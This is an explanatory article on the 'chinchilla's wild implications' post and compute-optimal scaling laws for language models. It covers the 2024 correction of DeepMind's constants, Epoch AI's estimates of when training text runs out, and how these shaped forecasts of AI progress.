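# "chinchilla's wild implications" and the argument that language models will run out of text

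## What did the post argue, and what does the scaling law behind it say?

"chinchilla's wild implications" is an essay about how companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published it in July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and its risks. The essay explained the consequences of a result that the AI company DeepMind had released that spring. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, summarizes the essay's thesis as the claim that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck for machine learning. This account relies on later works that discuss the essay, not on the essay itself.

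A language model learns by predicting text, which it processes as tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and one averages about 0.8 of an English word. A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. The loss, L, measures the model's error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. A loss of 2, in the usual units, means the model assigned a (geometric) average probability of about 14 percent to the token that actually came next. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It is roughly 6 × N × D, since each token takes about six operations per parameter.

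With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less data. Cleo Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, gives the example of a developer who can train either a 100-billion-parameter model on 5 percent of the available data or a 10-billion-parameter model on 50 percent. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Developers can estimate it before starting the full training run by using a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from N and D.

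### The belief the post challenged

The standard advice before 2022 came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. With plentiful data, for example, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and estimated that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger but use only about twice as much data.

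"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its own trends would eventually contradict each other. It advised spending most additional compute on larger models and increasing the data only slowly, so the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much data could support. It estimated that this would happen at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Training DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, presented in 2021, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range.

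Developers meanwhile built larger models and left the amount of data roughly where it was. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher was also trained on 300 billion, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on only 270 billion. In a dataset of 45 language models from 2018 to 2022, Nardo found that data had grown a little faster than Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, though much more slowly than DeepMind's later result would have required. Nardo also warns that if a scaling law implies developers shouldn't use more data, few people will run the experiments that could show the law to be wrong.

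### DeepMind's experiments

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

In the first method, the team trained models of each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the second, the team set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more tokens. For each budget, the final losses plotted against model size form a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones have seen too little text. The bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. The third method fitted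 a single equation to the final losses of all these runs.

The three methods agreed closely. If the best model size grows with compute C as Cᵃ and the best number of training tokens as Cᵇ, the estimates of a were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and those of b were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73 for a and 0.27 for b. When compute increases a hundredfold, the best amount of data therefore grows about tenfold under the new law, compared with about three and a half times under the old one. Under the new estimates, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, and one with 175 billion parameters on about 3.7 trillion, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

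It took longer to settle why the two groups disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, which developers normally reduce as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all runs regardless of length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 law on two datasets and found that the schedule was not essential to the disagreement. They traced the gap to the computation in the model's last layer, the length of the warmup phase at the start of training, and optimizer settings that should change with scale. After they corrected for these, their results matched DeepMind's law very well. This supports the 2022 result better than a replication alone would, because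 it also explains the earlier result.

DeepMind used three methods to estimate the best model size for the compute spent on Gopher, and they gave a range of 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this prediction, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

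The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer and a more precise copy of its weights. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, those changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, with none in between. Still, Chinchilla outperformed the larger model on almost every test, as they had predicted from the 400 smaller runs.

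### Reading the fitted law

The equation from the third method matters most for the post, because it gives a loss for any combination of size and data, including combinations nobody has trained. It has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the finite amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues give E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in their appendix.

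For Gopher, with N = 2.8 × 10¹¹ and D = 3 × 10¹¹, the size term is about 0.052 and the data term about 0.251, so limited data accounts for more than four-fifths of the loss that could in principle be eliminated. For Chinchilla, the size term is about 0.083 and the data term about 0.163. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.031, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.088, so the total falls from 1.993 to 1.937.

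If N grows without limit while D stays at 300 billion tokens, the size term approaches zero and the loss approaches 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, which is still slightly worse than Chinchilla's. On these constants, no model of any size could have matched Chinchilla with the amount of text the field was then using.

If most of the remaining error comes from data, further progress depends on more text, and the amount needed rises in step with model size. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports that the post relied on DeepMind's fitted constants when it suggested that developers could be "running out of data" for bigger models. Nardo reports that the argument also relied on an estimate that all publicly available text amounts to 3.2 trillion tokens, little more than twice what Chinchilla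 was trained on.

### The 2024 correction

Besiroglu and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, list the post among several works, including some of Epoch's own, that relied on wrong constants.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have DeepMind's raw data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's color. This gave them 245 runs, five of which they excluded as outliers. The published equation fitted the recovered points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the DeepMind paper's other two methods gave about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published margins of error were far too narrow, and the team calculates that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

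There turned out to be two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting procedure had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors at DeepMind confirmed. The corrected equation is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it changes the worked example as follows.

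| Constants | Model | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Published in 2022 | Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Corrected in 2024 | Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Corrected in 2024 | Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

With the corrected constants, Gopher still loses more from limited data than from limited size, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4.8. Chinchilla is close to balanced, as a compute-optimal model should be. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where α times the size term equals β times the data term, because shifting a little compute between size and data then gains nothing. For Chinchilla, both products are about 0.028 with the corrected constants. With the old constants, they were 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, which would have meant that even Chinchilla had seen far too little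 text.

The extreme comparison no longer holds, because a model of unlimited size trained on 300 billion tokens would now reach a loss of 1.949, lower than Chinchilla's 1.974. A larger model can therefore make up for missing data, but matching Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens would take roughly 2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

So the published constants made the shortage of data look worse than it was. At a fixed budget, a developer aiming for 70 tokens per parameter needs almost twice as many tokens as one aiming for 20. The post's main argument is more secure because it does not depend on this equation alone. DeepMind's other two methods both showed data and model size growing together, and under the corrected fit, a hundredfold increase in compute still requires about nine times as much data. A finite supply of text would still run short, only somewhat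 later.

### How firm is the 20-to-1 rule?

Besiroglu and colleagues find that the corrected fit is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, which is over a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked a more basic input, the parameter counts. The sizes DeepMind listed for its 50 model designs differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4 percent on average and by as much as 15.2 percent. They refitted the law with the listed sizes, with the standard formula and with a modified formula that reproduces most of the listed values. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time, and it varied least with compute when they used the standard formula.

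Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor raised or lowered the best ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made the best ratio rise or fall as budgets grew. They conclude that developers can still trust the rule. However, their study reanalyzes DeepMind's experiments, so it cannot show whether other data or training methods would lead to the same ratio.

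*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies repeatedly disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. One reason is that many groups fit their laws to runs at only one or a few ratios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of model size from that of data. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the paper's test for this problem. DeepMind's passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

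The form of the equation is also open to question. It adds a size term to a data term, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested this on two sets of training runs, 538 in all, and found that it is not quite true, because increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The additive law is accurate for balanced models, but its errors reach several percent where size and data are most out of proportion. On a loss of 2, even a 2 percent error is 0.04, which is more than the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla predicted with the corrected constants. Gopher, at about one token per parameter, was out of proportion, and the imaginary unlimited model is as far out of proportion as a model can be. The exact sizes of the terms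 in the table are therefore less reliable than their order.

Developers no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal model costs the least to train to a given loss, but a company that serves millions of users also pays each time the model runs, and a smaller model costs less to run. It therefore makes sense to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. In a tally of 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the median was 210 tokens per parameter for conventional models of 10 to 100 billion parameters, and about 6,800 for those below 1 billion. For the same compute, a run at 210 tokens per parameter uses more than three times as much text as a run at 20.

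## How much text is there, and when would it run out?

At 20 tokens per parameter, the post's 3.2 trillion tokens of public text would be enough to train a model with 160 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-3.

Cleo Nardo calculated when developers would reach that limit if compute kept growing at its 2018–2022 rate. Developers who followed DeepMind's law would run out of text in December 2023. If they had kept enlarging their datasets at the slower pace of earlier years, the same text would have lasted until May 2025. In Nardo's model, all additional compute goes into larger models once the text runs out.

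The post's estimate was much too low. Villalobos and colleagues cite RedPajama-Data-v2, an open dataset from 2023 with 30 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

### Epoch AI's first projection

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, cited the post as background and tried to estimate when language models would run out of text. They projected the growth of training datasets both by extending the historical trend and by calculating the compute-optimal dataset size for the compute they expected developers to have. They compared the two projections with estimates of the stock of English text.

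Using both the historical trend and the compute-based one, the team projected that high-quality text, the kind developers normally used, would run out in 2024, and both 90 percent intervals ended before 2026. For low-quality text, the median date was 2032 on the historical trend and 2040 on the compute-based one. The team summarized this range as 2030 to 2050.

The team calculated that good text would last about two more years, but it called its own assumptions unrealistic because they left out any major gain in data efficiency. It also polled some of its members, who on average gave a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They mostly expected developers to find a way around the shortage.

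### The 2024 model, step by step

In their 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues started from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, and multiplied three numbers:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

To estimate how many pages Google has indexed, the team took 100 words, measured the share of pages containing each one in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word occurs on 1 percent of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

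The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. Common tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, produce roughly one token for every four bytes. Multiplying the central estimates for page count, bytes per page and tokens per byte gives about 440 trillion tokens. The team instead simulated the full range of each input, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty in the page count.

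As a check, the team estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion. That total includes social media and other material that search engines don't reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web.

The effective stock is the raw stock adjusted for the removal of poor text and for several passes through the rest. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other groups' filtering experiments that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. Experiments on repetition suggested that repeated passes through a dataset could be as useful as one pass through a dataset 3 to 15 times as large. The team lowered the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make.

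The two adjustments nearly cancel. Keeping 20 percent of the text and multiplying by four for repetition turns 510 trillion tokens into about 400 trillion, but only about 100 trillion of those are new text and the rest are repeats. Villalobos and colleagues give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens in their published summary, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

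The 2022 estimate for high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. The team assumed that good text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, so the small supply of curated text limited the total. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition multiplied it by another two to five. Together these changes would raise the 2022 figure to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens. The new estimate also covers the web in all languages, while the old one covered only English. The estimate therefore rose mostly because the team changed its view of which text developers can use, and later findings about filtering or repetition could change it again.

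### When the lines cross

Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets of about 80 language models had grown 2.4-fold per year, and that the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. They averaged a projection of this trend with one based on future compute. Their median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text was 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. Writers often call this point the data wall, because new human text can no longer grow in step with compute.

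Estimates of when text will run out are less uncertain than estimates of how much there is, because training datasets are growing so fast. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, from April 2024, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla estimated that data on the internet grows by about 7 percent a year and training data by 200 percent. Even at the slower rate of 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger would last only about 2.6 years longer.

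For the same reason, using all private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and other closed platforms hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging apps about as many. Using this text would also gravely violate users' privacy, and no single company controls all of it. Paying people to write would be even slower. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

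The rule of 20 tokens per parameter determines how much compute a given stock of text can support. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Setting N to D/20 gives about 0.3 × D².

| Estimate of the stock | Tokens | Compute-optimal model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post, 2022 | 3.2 trillion | 160 billion parameters | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
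| Epoch AI, high-quality text, 2022 | 10 trillion | 500 billion parameters | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Epoch AI, projected for 2028 | 400 trillion | 20 trillion parameters | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The last row has 125 times as much text as the first and supports about 15,600 times as much compute. On the post's estimate, compute-optimal training would have hit its limit before GPT-4, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in just under three years, which again points to 2028.

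Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner. For a fixed amount of compute, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, so a ratio five times the compute-optimal one takes about 2.2 times as much text, and a ratio 100 times as high takes ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027 and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about tenfold and the 8-billion-parameter version nearly a hundredfold, but the cost usually leads developers to overtrain their largest models less.

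Newer designs may need more text even without deliberate overtraining. In many recent models, only a small share of the parameters is active for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which describes a model with 35 billion active parameters out of a trillion, puts the compute-optimal range at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. If other models of this type behave the same way, compute-optimal training would use two to three times as much text as Epoch assumed for the same compute, which would bring the shortage about a year closer.

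Running out of text wouldn't stop progress at once, because developers could keep enlarging models while training them on the same amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training would, but it would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expect it to keep progress going, at a slowing pace, for three to six years before it plateaus.

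### What developers use now

The largest training sets that developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026 contain far fewer than 300 trillion tokens. The figures below come from Microsoft AI's report, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the data-labeling company Kili Technology, and the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) last updated in February 2026.

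| Model | Date | Tokens seen in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 40 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, about half of them mixed images and text | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
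| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | 32 trillion | Kili Technology |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 30 trillion, plus 3.55 trillion in a later phase | Microsoft AI |
| Beam | November 2026 | 23.8 trillion | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Epoch's historical trend, starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, would give 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Meta was ahead of the trend in 2025, with 40 trillion. All the 2026 models in the table are below Meta's figure, and so well below the trend.

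The tracker may be missing the largest training runs. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and some developers of open-weight models haven't reported theirs either. The tracker has no figures for xAI's Grok-1, Cohere's Command-R+, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large or two Mistral models. NVIDIA says only that the dataset for one of its 2026 models exceeds 20 trillion tokens.

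The totals are also not strictly comparable. The developers of Motif 3, a model trained partly for Korean, used a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers the team compared. Some totals also include machine-written text. Arcee AI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion. Microsoft AI used no synthetic data in pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. Its total of 30 trillion tokens is therefore better evidence of how much human text a developer can gather, although it includes repeated passes over the same text.

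Beam's developers published a more detailed count. The model's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.73 passes. It was trained on its 3.6 trillion tokens of code 2.3 times and its 2.7 trillion tokens of science and mathematics 2.1 times, but on less than three-quarters of the available non-English web text. Even the English web text, with 5.5 trillion unique tokens, was used one and a half times on average. Either the team could not get more of it or they considered the remaining pages less useful than repeating the good ones. The most useful text can therefore run short long before the total runs out.

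### Access and language

Developers are not necessarily allowed to use every page on the web. Microsoft AI reports that its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The company also excludes sites on a US government list of notorious markets and buys some datasets under commercial agreements. It withholds the full list of sources, partly for legal and competitive reasons. Epoch bases its count on what Google indexes and does not subtract pages whose owners refuse to let developers use them.

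Collections with clear legal status are small by comparison. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library containing 242 billion tokens, about 0.6 percent of what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. Its public-domain text is almost entirely news and cultural works, with hardly any web pages.

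The worldwide total is also divided very unevenly among languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts Chinese at 1.3 percent of web content and English at nearly half. The same Chinese share of Epoch's effective stock would be about 4 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the post's estimate for all public text. Such shares are a rough guide, since the estimates for English that Villalobos and colleagues collected range from 20 to 59 percent.

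Much Chinese writing is also on closed platforms. WeChat and Douyin don't share data with outside developers, and Stan reports that Chinese publishers are adding bans on AI training. Nardo predicted in 2022 that the end of public text would favor companies with large private collections. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, but the plan covers fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare, so it may add little general Chinese prose.

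Smaller languages are already short of text. *Arkios* (2026) describes an English–Nepali model trained on 150 billion tokens and reports finding only about 4.18 billion unique tokens of public Nepali text. It calls this the binding constraint on the model's Nepali and says a larger model would probably improve mainly in English. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough Nepali for a model of about 200 million parameters.

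## How did the argument change forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from DeepMind's law in 2022. Many were estimating "timelines," the number of years until AI can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some expected quick gains because the law showed that developers had been wasting compute on oversized models. Others expected progress to slow once the text ran out, since the law also showed that developers needed much more text than they had been using.

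### Shorter or longer timelines?

Cleo Nardo listed eight consequences for forecasts. The case for shorter timelines began with the compute that developers had wasted. Google had spent about $12 million training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Using DeepMind's published equation, Nardo calculated that a model with 45 billion parameters, trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, would have reached the same loss with a quarter of the compute, which means Google wasted about $9 million. The constants corrected in 2024 reduce the saving to about half. Developers could make this saving immediately, without new ideas or new chips, but only once.

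A more lasting gain might come from data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. Under the 2020 law, models mainly needed more parameters, and Nardo saw no reason to expect that far fewer would be enough, since the human brain has more than any model of the time. Under DeepMind's law, models were limited by the amount of text they needed. People learn language from far less, so Nardo argued that better methods must be possible. Nardo was less confident in this argument than in the other seven.

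Felix Hofstätter, commenting on the report, replied that timelines might just as well get longer, because developers can count on buying more compute but not on having new ideas. Nardo compared the situation to a marathon runner who reaches the halfway point in an hour and a half. A spectator who then learns that her shoelaces were untied should expect a faster finish, because she did well despite a flaw she can fix. Another commenter, Paradiddle, objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, while research programs can stall for long periods because no one has the right idea. Matt Goldenberg added that finding a flaw suggests that large improvements exist but also leaves one fewer to find.

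Jacob Cannell drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same comparison with the brain, arguing that the existing way of training language models was far too inefficient with data to reach general intelligence. Cannell's disagreement with Nardo was about how soon anyone would find a better way for models to learn.

Past progress gives a rough idea of how fast models could improve without new text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though nobody knows how much of this comes from using data better. If the gain is split evenly between model size and data, the text needed falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Datasets were also growing 2.4-fold a year, so the combined effect was like having nearly four times as much text each year. With no new text, only the 1.6-fold gain would remain,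 unless research on data efficiency sped up.

The new law also complicated a well-known forecasting method. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated when AI would transform the economy by comparing models with biological "anchors," such as the number of connections in the human brain. Nardo pointed out that DeepMind's law implies slower growth in parameters, so models would match that anchor later. It also implies faster growth in data, so they would match an anchor based on the amount of data a person takes in sooner.

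The data anchors are too far apart to narrow forecasts much. On Nardo's assumptions of 100,000 words a day and two tokens per word, a person takes in about 3.7 billion tokens in 50 years, and Chinchilla was trained on almost 400 times as many. At the same rate, two million years of human ancestry come to 146 trillion tokens, more than three times the largest training set that any developer disclosed in 2025 or 2026.

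Some forecasters saw the result as a gain in capability rather than a bottleneck, because DeepMind had shown how to get much better models for the same money and any shortage of text was still some way off. They expected well-funded companies to solve the shortage with ordinary engineering, such as transcribing YouTube, filtering out harmful text or training on images, or by paying for more data. Their opponents answered that public text amounted to about 3 trillion tokens, that closed systems held only a few trillion more, and that AI would therefore need a new approach that didn't depend on huge datasets.

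The optimists were right about the near term, partly because the pessimists' estimate of public text was too low. Filtering, which the optimists had suggested, proved useful, but their other suggestions add less than they may seem to. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the video on the web is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens and all the images to 300 trillion, and they conclude that neither is enough to prevent a shortage.

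### How likely was a slowdown?

Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that there was a 20 percent chance of a marked slowdown by 2040. Villalobos and colleagues gave a reason why the estimate was no higher. Unlabeled text had never been scarce, so researchers had little incentive to economize on it and had probably missed some easy ways to use it more efficiently.

In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10 percent chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Epoch's figure isn't directly comparable, since it refers to training compute and has a deadline. Amodei and Epoch both treat a data shortage as a serious possibility that probably won't stop progress.

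In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) presented the disagreement as a debate between an invented skeptic and believer. The skeptic assumes that training an AI that can write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP, and concludes that developers would need about 100,000 times as much text as they have. Doubling data efficiency a few times would still leave them far short.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the estimate of the stock of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10³⁵ FLOP calls for about 580,000 trillion tokens, so the skeptic must be assuming a supply of roughly 6 trillion. With Epoch's later estimate of 300 trillion, the shortfall is about 2,000-fold, still far more than private messages or a few more passes over the data could make up. The believer, however, disputes the assumption behind the 10³⁵ FLOP requirement, which is that a model gets there only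 by predicting text better.

The believer's case relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that solves a hard problem one time in a hundred can learn from those successes, and its success rate might rise to ten in a hundred, then ninety. It can then move on to harder problems. The model doesn't need to judge its own work perfectly, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

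The skeptic replies that reinforcement learning had only brought out abilities a model already had. Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce human-level general AI by 2040. The other 30 percent covers the skeptic's doubts about data and about whether language models understand anything. Amodei told Patel that data would probably not be a "blocker" because developers have many sources of it and many ways to generate it, but he declined to give details.

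Press coverage was often more alarming than the forecasts. When headlines in April 2024 warned that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year, Epoch's director told Semafor that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of Epoch's June 2024 study, spoke of "a serious bottleneck" in an interview carried by PBS, but Villalobos and colleagues concluded in the study that developers would probably overcome it.

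### How much compute can the text support?

A shortage of text matters only once developers can afford enough compute to use it all. Vladimir Nesov estimated when that would be in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*. At r tokens per parameter, the compute that D training tokens can support is

C = 6 × D² / r

More text supports much more compute, but the same amount of text supports less compute if the best ratio of tokens to parameters is higher. Nesov collected conflicting measurements of how the best ratio changes as compute grows. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 suggest 41 tokens per parameter at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rising slowly after that. DeepSeek's experiments suggest a falling ratio, about 12 at similar compute. Nesov concluded that the best ratio for the largest runs could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

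Nesov's calculation assumes 100 trillion tokens of useful text and 20 passes over it, so training uses 2,000 trillion tokens. Extending Meta's trend gives a ratio of about 70 tokens per active parameter. Small-scale experiments suggest that repeating text raises the best ratio, so Nesov roughly doubled it to 150. The result is a model with 13 trillion active parameters that takes 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train, about 10,000 times the compute Nesov assumed for GPT-4.

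This is only about three times the compute at which Epoch expected text to run out in 2028. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, text would run out less than a year later under Nesov's assumptions. The delay is short because Epoch had already allowed for some repetition, and the higher ratio of tokens to parameters cancels most of the benefit of the additional passes. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 2,000 trillion tokens would support 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than seven times as much.

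Developers might run out of money before they run out of text. Nesov calculated that a six-month run of 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 15 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, at a cost of about $800 billion, and would draw 30 gigawatts of power, though newer chips will lower the cost. Developers can already afford to train small models on all the available text. A model with 9 billion parameters could make 60 passes through 100 trillion tokens for about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Nesov estimated a large 2024 cluster could supply in three months. Text therefore runs out first for the small, cheap models that companies run most often.

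### From more text to more practice

Forecasts in 2022 mostly assumed that models would keep improving through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In September 2024, OpenAI used another method to improve its models when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

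In OpenAI's charts for o1, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 33 to 66 percent as OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from longer reasoning, although the model would have used the extra time less effectively without the training. A company pays for reinforcement learning once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question.

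Developers at first used so little reinforcement learning that it added little to the compute needed for training. By July 2025, xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute about 5.5-fold, so developers need more additional compute to repeat the early gains.

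Developers kept pushing in this direction anyway. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the major gains of the preceding months to more compute for reinforcement learning, and reports that pretraining was also still improving. The largest disclosed training sets hardly grew between 2025 and 2026, which fits this account, although OpenAI and Google publish too little to confirm it for their own models. The account also counters the skeptic in Dwarkesh Patel's debate, who doubted that reinforcement learning could add anything new.

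ESRogs, a commenter on Nardo's report, foresaw much of this in 2022, predicting that developers would get around the data limit by having models generate more data and keeping only what passed an evaluation. ESRogs expected most of the work to go into designing the generation and the evaluation.

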